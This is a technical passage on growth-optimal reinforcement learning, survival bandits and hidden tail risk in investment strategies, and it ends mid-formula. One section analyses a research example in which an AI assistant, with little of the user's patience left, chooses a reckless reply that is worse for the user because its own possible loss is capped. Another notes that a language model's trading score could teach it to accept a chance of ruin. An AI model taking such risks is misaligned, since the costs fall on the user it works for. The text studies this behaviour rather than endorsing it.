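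The researchers also tried the method with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that updates its policy after each complete run. They used two tasks, cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and reacher, in which a jointed arm must move its tip to a target. To test robustness, they doubled the pole's length after training and made one of the arm's links 50% longer. On cart-pole, the transformed version did slightly better than the standard one. On reacher, it still worked with the longer link, while the standard version earned close to the minimum reward.

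The cart-pole result is hard to explain by ergodicity. The agent earns one point per step until the pole falls, so its total always rises by the same amount and the function the formula gives is linear. A linear function should leave the best policy unchanged. The small gain could be chance, since each version had only five training runs, or a side effect of rescaling the rewards.

The method needs a full run before it can estimate anything, and it assumes that the right transformation depends only on the accumulated reward. In other tasks, the transformation might also depend on the agent's state and actions. The coin experiment has another weakness as a model for real decisions, because the agent stakes all its wealth in every round of the run used to learn the dynamics. This is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that cannot start over would lose most of its wealth during that run.

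### Adding a geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, leave the rewards as they are and add a second term to the objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] + \lambda\,G.$$

Here $G$ is the time-average growth rate and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent maximizes discounted reward as usual, and at $\lambda = 1$ it maximizes only $G$.

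The agent must estimate $G$ as it learns. When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors is a suitable estimate. For the coin at full stake, this is the square root of $1.5 \times 0.6$, or about 0.95 a round. Rewards in other tasks can be negative, so the algorithm instead adds up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps, takes the $N$th root of the total's absolute value, and restores the sign. It then uses the result in Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value.

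A two-round window shows why this can work. If a player starts with 100 dollars and stakes everything each round, their wealth changes by +125, −10, −10 or −64 dollars. The average change is positive, but the signed square roots of the changes average about −0.8. At a stake of one quarter, they average about +0.8. Taking roots shrinks the rare large gain more than the frequent small losses, so the agent learns to stake less. Baumann and colleagues report that with $\lambda = 1$ the agent learns a winning strategy.

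In lunar lander, where the agent has to land a small spacecraft, every positive $\lambda$ that Sheng and Baumann tried gave a higher median score than standard Q-learning, and most values did in cart-pole. The method currently works only when the agent chooses from a limited list of actions, and designers have to tune both $\lambda$ and $N$.

The root also shrinks large losses, which could be dangerous outside these tasks. With $N = 5$, a window that loses 100,000 points counts only ten times as much as one that loses 1 point. The logarithm instead gives more and more weight to losses as wealth approaches zero. The theory behind the method also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it does not cover fatal mistakes.

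### Repeating the bet during training

*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) keeps the agent's reward in ordinary wealth and changes only the training. The agent makes the same kind of choice many times within one episode, and its gains and losses compound.

In their first test, the agent chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that halves it with probability $p$ and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected wealth should switch to the safe action when $p$ passes

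$$p_E = \frac{2-1.2}{2-0.5} \approx 0.53.$$

An agent that maximizes growth should switch earlier, at

$$p_T = \frac{\ln(2/1.2)}{\ln(2/0.5)} \approx 0.37.$$

Agents that made one choice per episode switched near the first value. With repeated choices, the switch moved toward the second.

The second test lets the agent invest any share of its wealth in an asset that triples with probability $p$ and loses 80 percent of its value otherwise. When $p = 1/2$, investing everything maximizes expected wealth, while the Kelly fraction is 37.5 percent. The agent picks one share per episode and keeps it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. With more rounds, the agents' choices came close to the Kelly fraction. Agents that had to learn one policy for all values of $p$ needed longer training.

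Verbruggen and colleagues explain that this works because typical outcomes dominate what the agent experiences, even though the reward is still final wealth minus starting wealth. Over 20 rounds at even odds, the expected reward is highest when the agent invests everything. At full investment, however, about 87 percent of the expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 18 good rounds out of 20, which occur about once in 5,000 episodes, and the agent loses money in three episodes out of four.

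Training details may also matter. In the first test, the network minimized a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Minimizing squared error produces an estimate of the mean, while minimizing absolute error produces an estimate of the median. As repeated bets spread the outcomes further apart, the network's estimates would therefore move from the mean toward the median. If this is part of the explanation, agents with a different loss function or much more training could overbet again, because the objective itself doesn't rule it out.

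### Risk-sensitive learning

Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning have worked on objectives other than the mean since the 1970s. One common choice is exponential utility, in which a total reward of $w$ has a value such as $1 - 2^{-\lambda w}$, so each additional point is worth less than the one before. This utility suits the coin game poorly because, with $\lambda = 0.01$, a player should stake about 36 dollars a round whether they hold 100 dollars or a million, so their wealth cannot compound. In the 2023 experiments, agents trained with a cautious exponential utility staked nothing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that exponential utility maximizes long-run growth only where accumulated reward rises roughly as the logarithm of time, for example when a robot arm moves quickly toward a target and then slows down for the final adjustments.

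Another choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst share of cases. On a single trip, the worst 5 percent of results on the delivery robot's direct route average 72 points, so CVaR at that level favors the safe route. The worst 10 percent average 81 points, which is enough to favor the direct route. Over many steps, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) discusses, a plan that is best under CVaR at the start may no longer be best once the agent has seen some results, so the right action can depend on the whole history. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), exponential utility is, under fairly general assumptions, the only measure based purely on the distribution of outcomes that avoids this problem. Expected value and the worst case are its two extremes. Methods that maximize growth differ from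 both approaches mainly in deriving the amount of caution from the way rewards accumulate instead of leaving it to the designer.

### Log wealth in larger systems

So far, researchers have tested the three growth methods only on coin games and small simulated tasks such as cart-pole, reacher and lunar lander. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has a good measure of how non-ergodic the usual test tasks are, so it is hard to tell whether a better score has anything to do with ergodicity.

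In betting and trading, designers already know that wealth compounds, so they can use its logarithm directly. In the football test by Grady and colleagues, agents can be trained with the change in the logarithm of the bankroll after each match day as the reward. Over a season, these changes add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one.

The largest use of the idea so far is in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026), which describes the training of a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of agents. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than the group. With log wealth as the score, an attempt that loses everything scores minus infinity, and no algorithm can use that number. For the trading tasks, Zarov and colleagues therefore give attempt $i$, which multiplies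 its wealth by $X_i$, the score

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\text{average of } X^{\beta} \text{ in the group}} - 1\right].$$

In this formula, $\beta$ controls the attitude to risk. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score becomes the attempt's log wealth minus the group's average, as Kelly's rule requires. At $\beta = 1$, maximizing the score maximizes expected wealth. The score cannot fall below $-1/\beta$. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.2582$, which sets this floor at about −3.9. In their training runs, the ranking of attempts by score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by log wealth.

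They describe the method as a way to make the agents more risk-averse. The agents do take less risk than if they maximized expected wealth, but slightly more than Kelly's rule prescribes. For a large group, maximizing the score amounts to maximizing the expected value of $X^{\beta}$, a power utility with a risk aversion of about 0.74. In the continuous-time model, an investor with that utility stakes 1.35 times the Kelly fraction. This keeps 88 percent of the maximum growth but raises the chance of ever losing half the starting sum from 50 to about 72 percent.

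The floor also changes how the model treats ruin. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts in a group leave their wealth unchanged. If the last one loses 99 percent, it scores about −2.6, and if it loses everything, it scores −3.9. Total ruin therefore counts as only about one and a half times as bad as a 99 percent loss. The model could learn to accept a small chance of ruin for large enough gains elsewhere, whereas a strict Kelly bettor would refuse it however large the gains.

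## Bandit problems with budgets and the risk of ruin

In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent that makes a bad pull misses only the reward that a better arm would have given. If pulls also use up a limited budget, a bad pull leaves the agent with fewer chances to use what it has learned. How much this matters depends on whether running out of budget is the normal end of the game or a disaster.

### Budgets that only run down

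*Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) studies a model in which every pull has a cost and the agent plays until it has spent its budget. With a large budget, the agent should favor the arm with the highest reward per unit of cost. Suppose a pull of arm A costs 6 dollars and earns 9 on average, while a pull of arm B costs 5 and earns 7. With 1,000 dollars, A is the better choice, because it earns 1.50 per dollar spent and B earns only 1.40. With 10 dollars, B is better, because the agent can pull it twice and earn 14 on average, but can pull A only once and earn 9. Choosing the best set of pulls within a budget is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

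The agent has to spend some of its budget on inferior arms to learn the average rewards. Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that the regret of their methods grows only logarithmically with the budget, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 dollars therefore adds about as much regret as raising it from 100 to 1,000.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) allows several resources at once. Each pull gives a reward and uses up resources, and the game ends when any resource runs out. In the paper's simplest example, there are as many arms as resources. Every pull earns 1 point, and each arm uses one unit of its own resource and nothing else. With 100 units of each of five resources, an agent that sticks to one arm earns 100 points, while one that rotates through all five earns 500.

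A shop that tests prices has the same kind of problem. Suppose it has 100 items and expects 200 customers. At 50 cents, 80 percent of customers buy, and at 1 dollar, 30 percent do. If the shop always charges 50 cents, it sells out after about 125 customers and takes in 50 dollars. If it always charges 1 dollar, it sells about 60 items for 60 dollars. It does best to charge 80 customers 50 cents and the other 120 customers 1 dollar, which sells about 100 items over all 200 customers and brings in about 68 dollars.

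Badanidiyuru and colleagues find such mixtures with a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and the limits are all simple weighted sums. If $\xi_x$ is the number of times the agent pulls arm $x$, $r_x$ is the arm's average reward and $c_{i,x}$ is its average use of resource $i$, the program is

$$\max \sum_x \xi_x r_x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x \xi_x c_{i,x} \le B_i \ \text{ for every resource } i.$$

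Its solution also gives a value to each resource. In the shop, one more item would be worth 20 cents and one more customer 24 cents, so the initial stock is worth 20 dollars and the initial customers 48 dollars, for a total of 68 dollars. At either selling price, the shop's expected earnings equal the expected value of the stock and customers it uses up, so its takings plus the value of what remains cannot rise on average. By the optional stopping theorem, no policy can have expected takings above 68 dollars.

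A learning agent doesn't know the prices of the resources or the averages. One of the paper's two algorithms adjusts its estimated prices as it uses up the resources, and favors arms with a high optimistic reward for their estimated cost. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{m/B},$$

where $m$ is the number of arms, $B$ is the smallest budget and OPT is the expected reward of the best policy for an agent that knows the odds. With 10 arms and a smallest budget of 1,000, the second term is a tenth of OPT. With a budget of 10 it equals OPT, so the agent might learn too late to earn anything. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which means that a cleverer algorithm could not remove this difficulty in the worst case.

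### Budgets that refill

*Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) covers bandit problems where pulling an arm can add to a resource as well as use it up, as when a shop receives deliveries. The agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and it stays below a constant if the agent knows the probabilities of each arm's outcomes.

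When the odds are known and there is only one resource, the policy resembles that of a company that pays out any money above a chosen reserve. It lets the resource run down when it is above a threshold and builds it up when it is below. The threshold is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds left. Such a small reserve is enough because the chance of a losing streak long enough to exhaust it falls exponentially with its size. The threshold drops to zero near the end, so the agent leaves little of the resource unused.

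The model assumes a safe arm that earns nothing but never reduces any resource and raises each of them on average. The agent must play this arm when a resource is nearly gone, so running out only delays the agent. A shop, for example, can close until its next delivery.

Kumar and Kleinberg also consider the case where no mixture of arms replenishes every resource on average. Some weighted total of the resources then shrinks or at best stays level on average, whatever the agent does. If it shrinks, the supply eventually runs out. If it stays level, regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

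A refilling budget can also be used purely to identify the best arm. In *SHPRR* (2026), the agent may fall short of a baseline reward by only a limited total during this search. A pull that earns more than the baseline restores some of this allowance. The model also needs a limit on the number of pulls, because otherwise the agent could keep testing indefinitely by using a good arm to restore its allowance.

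### When running out ends the game

A bankrupt investor or a halted drug trial has no safe arm to switch to. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that stops for good when its budget reaches zero. Their example is a trial that doctors must stop if the harm from the treatments exceeds a limit set in advance by an ethics committee. The agent starts with $B$ units, and each pull wins one unit, loses one or leaves the budget unchanged. It plays for at most $T$ rounds, where $T$ is much larger than $B$.

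The main experiment uses three arms. The last column gives the chance that an agent with one unit eventually goes broke if it plays only that arm.

| Arm | Loses 1 | No change | Wins 1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin from 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 100% |

Arm 1 is the most profitable, but arm 2 is the safest, because it wins twice as often as it loses. An agent that knew the odds would play arm 2 until it had a comfortable reserve and then switch to arm 1. Over a long game its expected total reward is roughly

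$$(\text{chance of survival}) \times (\text{best average reward}) \times T.$$

An agent that doesn't know the odds has to explore at the start, when its budget is small and mistakes are most dangerous.

### Why no policy is best on every problem

When ruin is possible, a single early mistake can have a cost that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Suppose an agent has 3 units and two arms that each win or lose one unit per pull. The good arm wins 60 percent of the time and the bad one 50 percent. If the agent plays only the good arm, it survives with probability $1-(2/3)^3$, or 70.4 percent. If it plays the bad arm once and then only the good arm, that probability falls to 67.9 percent. A survivor gains 0.2 units per round on average, so the one bad pull lowers the expected gain by about 0.005 units per round, or about 4,900 units over a million rounds.

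The agent cannot know which arm to pull first. If it starts with arm 1, it makes the mistake whenever arm 2 is the good one, and a random choice is wrong half the time. So for every policy, there is a problem on which another policy does better by an amount proportional to $T$. This means no policy can have sublinear regret on every problem, even though a single pull can lose at most one unit.

Riou and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker goal, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if every policy that does better on one problem does worse on another. They apply this test separately to the chance of ruin and the total reward.

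This test is easy to pass when only the risk of ruin is measured. Even a policy that always plays arm 1 passes, because any policy that ever tries another arm is more likely to go broke on problems where arm 1 is the safest. The test is harder to pass when total reward is measured, because another policy can play arm 1 until it has a large budget and only then try the other arms. That policy loses almost nothing when arm 1 is best and gains a great deal when it is not.

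### The lower bound on ruin

The bound that Riou and colleagues prove depends on a number $\gamma_k$ for each arm, which measures how hard it is for that arm to bankrupt the agent. An arm with good odds can bankrupt the agent only if its results look like those of a losing arm for long enough. The KL divergence measures how improbable this is per round. Dividing it by the losing arm's average loss per round gives the improbability per unit lost, and $\gamma_k$ is the smallest value this ratio can take.

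The losing arm that arm 1 most easily resembles by chance has the probabilities of winning and losing swapped, so it loses 50 percent of the time and wins 40 percent. The KL divergence between the two arms is 0.0223 per round and the losing arm's average loss is 0.1 per round, so $\gamma_1 = 0.0223/0.1 = 0.223$.

The same number solves a simpler equation. If $X$ is the arm's reward in one round, $\gamma_k$ is the positive solution of

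$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\gamma_k X}\right] = 1.$$

This is the condition that defines an insurer's adjustment coefficient, applied to one pull instead of a stream of premiums and claims. With rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the solution satisfies

$$e^{-\gamma_k} = \frac{P(\text{loss})}{P(\text{win})},$$

which is the gambler's ratio $r$, so an agent that plays only arm $k$ with $B$ units goes broke with probability $e^{-\gamma_k B}$. If the arm loses at least as often as it wins, $\gamma_k$ is zero. The safest arm has the highest $\gamma_k$, although Riou and colleagues once describe it as having the lowest.

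For an agent with several unknown arms, choose any positive weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The bound is

$$\exp\left(-B\sum_k \alpha_k\gamma_k\right).$$

If a policy's chance of ruin is below this value on one problem, it must be above it on another. The weights can favor arms that look promising beforehand. If no arm does, equal weights are the natural choice, and the agent's protection then depends on the average of the arms' coefficients instead of the best one.

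### A separate budget for each arm

A simple family of policies, called EXPLOIT, achieves the bound exactly. The agent divides its budget among the arms, then adds each arm's winnings to that arm's share and subtracts its losses. The agent may play any arm whose share is not empty.

The order in which it plays the arms makes no difference to its chance of ruin. One can imagine each arm's results written on a list in advance, with the agent reading the next line whenever it plays that arm. The agent goes broke only if every list eventually uses up its share. The lists are independent, so the chance of ruin is the product

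$$e^{-\gamma_1 B_1}\times e^{-\gamma_2 B_2}\times\dots\times e^{-\gamma_K B_K},$$

where $B_k$ is arm $k$'s share. The agent can therefore use the freedom that remains to earn more. EXPLOIT-UCB does so with a standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the observed average of each arm that the agent has seldom tried. It plays the arm with the highest score among those with something left.

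EXPLOIT's weakness is that it may abandon a good arm after a little bad luck. If arm 1 in the experiment gets a share of 3 units, it uses them up with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent, and the agent then abandons it. In a long game, EXPLOIT-UCB therefore earns about 0.071 points per round on average, including runs that go broke. An equally safe policy that always returned to arm 1 would earn about 0.094.

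EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE lets the agent try abandoned arms again once its budget has grown enough. When the budget passes $nB^2$, the agent discards the old shares and divides its whole budget equally among the arms again, and it repeats this at $2nB^2$, $3nB^2$ and so on. Riou and colleagues recommend setting $n$ near the natural logarithm of $T$, which is about 10 for a game of 20,000 rounds. An agent that starts with 9 units then divides its budget again at 810 units, giving each of three arms 270. The chance that arm 1 loses all of its share is about 1 in $10^{26}$, so the agent now has enough budget to find out which arm has the highest average reward.

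With this choice of $n$, the policy is Pareto-optimal for total reward, at least for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. It must be given the length of the game, $T$, in advance. This requirement is plausible, since even an agent that knows the odds should stay longer with the safest arm if it has more future rewards to protect. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal on all problems without being given $T$.

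If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, the last loss charged to one arm's share of the budget may exceed what is left of that share and use up part of another arm's. Allowing for this can reduce the budget in the guarantee by up to $K+1$ units with $K$ arms. With three arms, that is up to 4 units, which is a small part of a budget of 1,000 but nearly half of a budget of 9.

### Three arms and nine units

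Riou and colleagues ran each method 200 times on the three arms above, with 9 units and 20,000 rounds. They also tested Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible set of odds for each arm from its past results and plays the arm that looks best under those odds.

| Method | Runs that ended in ruin | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 14,030 |
| UCB | 10% | 18,012 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% | 18,907 |
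| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=10$ | 4.5% | 19,106 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=1$ | 8% | 18,408 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=100$ | 7.5% | 18,508 |

Thompson sampling, one of the best methods for ordinary bandit problems, was by far the most dangerous here. Its random choices led it to keep trying arms even when its budget was too small to cover the possible losses.

The formula predicts how often the EXPLOIT methods should fail. With 3 units for each arm, the chance of ruin is

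$$0.8^3 \times 0.5^3 \times 1 = 6.4\%.$$

Dividing the budget again later adds almost nothing to this. In 200 runs, one would expect about 13 ruins, give or take three or four. The four EXPLOIT methods had between 9 and 16, so the differences among them are probably due to chance. UCB had 20, which is only weak evidence that it is riskier.

If the agent had known from the start that arm 2 was the safest, it could have put all 9 units on that arm. Its chance of ruin would have been $0.5^9$, or about 0.2 percent, some 30 times lower than 6.4 percent. Most of the difference comes from arm 3, whose share of the units gives no protection. An agent that knew only that arm 3 was bad could put 4 units on arm 1 and 5 on arm 2, cutting its risk to 1.3 percent. An agent that knows nothing about the arms needs about 20 units to be as safe as an informed agent with 9.

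If the budget is split equally, the risk of ruin rises with the number of arms. With nine arms, one good arm like arm 2 and eight like arm 3, the good arm gets only one unit and the chance of ruin is 50 percent.

Riou and colleagues also tested harder and easier problems. In one, the agent again had 9 units, but the two profitable arms earned only 0.04 and 0.01 units per round. EXPLOIT-UCB went broke in 40 percent of runs, as the formula predicts. The three versions of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE went broke in 52 to 56 percent, which exceeds the paper's bound by more than chance would explain. With $n=10$, the agent should divide its budget again only when it reaches 810 units, which would take about 20,000 rounds even with the best arm. The simulated versions may have started exploring earlier than the published rule permits.

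With a budget of 30 units and a fairly easy set of arms, ruin almost disappeared and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. Extra caution helps mainly when the budget is small.

Fewer ruins did not always mean lower regret, either. On another problem, EXPLOIT-UCB ran out of budget in 7 percent of runs and Thompson sampling in 18 percent, yet Thompson sampling had the lower regret because its surviving runs found the best arm more often. This measure of regret counts ruin only as a loss of future reward. That may suit an investor who manages many small funds, but not a drug trial in which the budget stands for harm to patients.

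### A penalty for ruin

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, count ruin as a harm in itself. Their agent tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{final budget} - \text{initial budget}] - \lambda\,P(\text{ruin}),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes it more cautious. Before each pull, it simulates 100 possible futures for every arm by drawing at random from that arm's past rewards. It scores each arm by its average simulated result, including the penalty for ruin, and adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried.

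They tested the method on eight arms whose average rewards were close to zero, over 500 rounds, with a small starting budget of 0.5. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs. A run that ends in ruin counts as a final budget of zero.

| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| New method, $\lambda = 0$ | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| New method, $\lambda = 1$ | 42.7% | 1.62 |
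| New method, $\lambda = 10$ | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| New method, $\lambda = 100$ | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| New method, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Even without a penalty, the agent does better than UCB because its simulations include the rewards it would miss after going broke. A moderate penalty raises both survival and average wealth. Raising the penalty beyond $\lambda = 100$ improves survival slightly but lowers average wealth. About a quarter of runs still fail at the largest penalty, since the agent has to try unknown arms with a very small budget before it can tell which are dangerous.

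An earlier method explores less when the budget is low. In this test it survived in 20.4 percent of runs, barely more often than UCB. It does not account for how widely each arm's rewards vary, which largely determines the risk of ruin here.

The simulations can only repeat losses that the agent has already seen. If an arm has a large loss once in 100 pulls, an agent that has played it 50 times has a 61 percent chance of having seen none. Its simulated futures would then contain no such loss, so no value of $\lambda$ would make it careful.

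### Little time and little to lose

An agent that knows all the odds can still take reckless risks when its budget is low. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) attribute this to limited liability. An agent with 10 units can lose at most 10, even if its action does far more damage to the person it works for.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. The user ends the conversation when that patience runs out. With one reply left and 10 points of patience, the assistant has three options.

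| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer would serve the user best, but the assistant picks the very detailed one because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20.

With plenty of patience left, the same assistant gives the moderate answer. With little patience and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail and builds the user's trust slowly, because running out of patience would forfeit many later rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of these results for a general class of problems. Berry and Fristedt's gambler, who tries the unknown bet only with the last unit, also has little to lose by then.

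A larger penalty for the worst result doesn't help in this model, because the assistant still cannot lose more than its 10 points. The designers could instead reward a neutral reaction from the user. A bonus of more than 8 points would make the assistant ask for more detail, which is safe but not the reply the user would prefer. They could also make the assistant plan over a longer horizon. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stopped choosing a risky action when its horizon grew from 100 to 200 steps.

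A separate penalty for ruin, like that of Veroutis and Godin, affects the assistant but doesn't make it rank the options as the user does. The very detailed answer ends the conversation less often than the moderate one, so the assistant still prefers it until the penalty exceeds 160 points. Above that, the assistant asks for more detail. It never gives the moderate answer, because the penalty is the same whether the user loses 20 points or 100. To get the moderate answer, the designers would have to penalize the assistant for the user's full loss.

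### Spending the budget so that the answer no longer matters

In all these bandit models, the agent can learn about the arms but cannot change them. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) considers agents that can also change their situation so that they no longer need the missing information.

In their example, a rescue robot deep in a mine has 14 percent of its battery left and detects a gas that is either methane or smoke. It can use 6 percent to test which gas it is or 6 percent to open the ventilation doors, but it can't do both and still reach the surface. Once the mine is ventilated, the main shaft is a safe way out with either gas, so the robot doesn't need to know which one it detected.

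Guo and Wang define the smallest starting budget with which some strategy can keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit. Suppose that after the test, the robot needs another 5 percent of its battery if the gas is methane and 9 percent if it is smoke. Testing first is safe only if the robot starts with at least 15 percent. If the robot opens the doors first and then needs 7 percent to leave through ventilated air, it is safe with at least 13 percent. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore 13 percent, and a robot with 14 percent should open the doors first.

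They also prove how much less evidence an agent needs if it can sometimes reach a state where the same action works in every case. With a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, an agent that never reaches such a state must gather evidence that separates the two possibilities by a KL divergence of at least 2.65. If the agent reaches such a state half the time, the minimum falls to about 0.69, and if it does so at least 90 percent of the time, the minimum is zero.

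In simulated computer failures and a simple navigation task, their planner recovered more often within the permitted failure rate than the comparison methods. This advantage disappeared when they replaced the actions that make one remedy work for several faults with actions that cost the same but lacked this effect. The planner needs a list of possible faults and estimates of what each action would do under each fault, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have.

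## Strategies that win often and hide a rare ruinous loss

People usually list possible faults from experience, which is a poor guide to losses that are both rare and large. Suppose an investment strategy gains 1 percent a month with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. Its expected return is −0.01 percent a month, so it is a slightly bad bet even for someone who cares only about averages. But the chance of 36 gains in a row is $0.99^{36}$, or about 70 percent, so most people who try the strategy for three years will see their money grow by 43 percent. About 70 percent of people who use it for ten years will lose everything.

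### Average return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a strategy by its average return, its volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) and the Sharpe ratio, which combines the two:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{return on a safe asset}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}.$$

A higher ratio means more reward for each unit of volatility. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) gives the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, an annual ratio of 0.98 for 1992 to 1999.

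In a 36-month record without the rare loss, the measured average return is 1 percent a month instead of −0.01 percent, and the measured volatility is zero instead of 10 percent. If the safe asset pays nothing, the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite, while the true one is about zero. A real fund's returns would also fluctuate harmlessly. If these fluctuations had a standard deviation of 0.5 percent a month, the measured annual Sharpe ratio would be about 7.

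These measures can mislead even when they are accurate. If the strategy gains 2 percent in a normal month and still has a 1 percent chance each month of losing everything, its true average return is almost 1 percent a month and its true annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.33. A volatile stock fund could have the same average and volatility with almost no chance of falling to zero. A Kelly bettor who knew the odds would put 49 percent of their wealth into this strategy each month, while one who trusted its record of no losses would put in everything.

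### What a clean record proves

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. Doctors call the approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

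After 36 clean months, the bound on the strategy's monthly risk is 8 percent, eight times the true figure. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 clean months, or almost 25 years. The bound also gives little assurance over a long future. If the true rate equaled the bound after $n$ clean trials, the next $n$ trials would include a failure 95 percent of the time. A Bayesian who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of a failure in those trials at about one half.

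The rule can also make safe things look dangerous. If a harmless drug is tested on 300 people, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the frequency of every side effect that none of them had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can suggest higher frequencies than the real ones, and that regulators have companies use it anyway.

The bound limits how often failures occur, but not how large they are. If losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next loss is larger than all $n$ previous losses with probability $1/(n+1)$. When losses are heavy-tailed, such as an insurer's Pareto claims, a new record loss is on average about twice as large as the old record.

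Dependence between trials weakens the bound. If market conditions change only once a year, and a crash year ruins the strategy, 36 clean months amount to three trials, and the bound is 63 percent a year. Watching more funds may not help, because funds that look unrelated can fail together. In an example from Lo, a rare shock hits two funds in one period out of a thousand. The ordinary correlation between their returns is below 1 percent, but during the shock it is about 91 percent.

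The bound also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which becomes harder to defend the longer one waits for data. Lo calculates that estimating a 5 percent annual risk with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years, and no market stays the same for that long.

### A fund that sells crash insurance

Lo's best-known example is a hypothetical hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. It sells put options on the S&P 500, which are contracts that pay the buyer if the index falls below an agreed level. That level is about 7 percent below the index at the time of sale, and the options last at most three months, so most expire without paying anything and the fund keeps what the buyers paid for them. Lo applied this strategy to actual market prices from 1992 to 1999, starting with 10 million dollars.

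| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of 10 million dollars | about 272 million | about 37 million |

The fund lost nearly a third of its value in August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed, but it gained 27 percent in October and ended the year up 87 percent. The eight years contain no crash like that of October 1987, and the economics blog Econbrowser points out that a large enough fall will eventually wipe out the fund's capital. An investor might have mistaken the 1998 recovery for evidence that the strategy could survive a crisis.

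Selling this kind of protection can be a sound business. Lo compares it to catastrophe reinsurance, in which companies insure other insurers against disasters. Those companies study the possible losses and hold reserves against them, while the fund's investors might not know they are insuring anyone.

Investors might not recognize the danger even if the fund disclosed its holdings. Lo describes a second fund that reproduces the risk of selling a put option by trading only shares and cash. It buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as the price rises, which looks like ordinary bargain hunting. An investor who saw a list of such holdings for 500 different shares would have trouble spotting the risk.

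### Imitating a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that a manager without any skill can imitate any record of steady gains, with a probability that depends only on the size of the gains. Suppose the manager wants to multiply a fund of $w$ dollars by $x$ this year, relative to some benchmark. The manager sells $xw$ options, each of which pays 1 dollar if an event with probability $1-1/x$ occurs. At a fair price, these bring in

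$$xw\left(1-\frac1x\right) = xw - w$$

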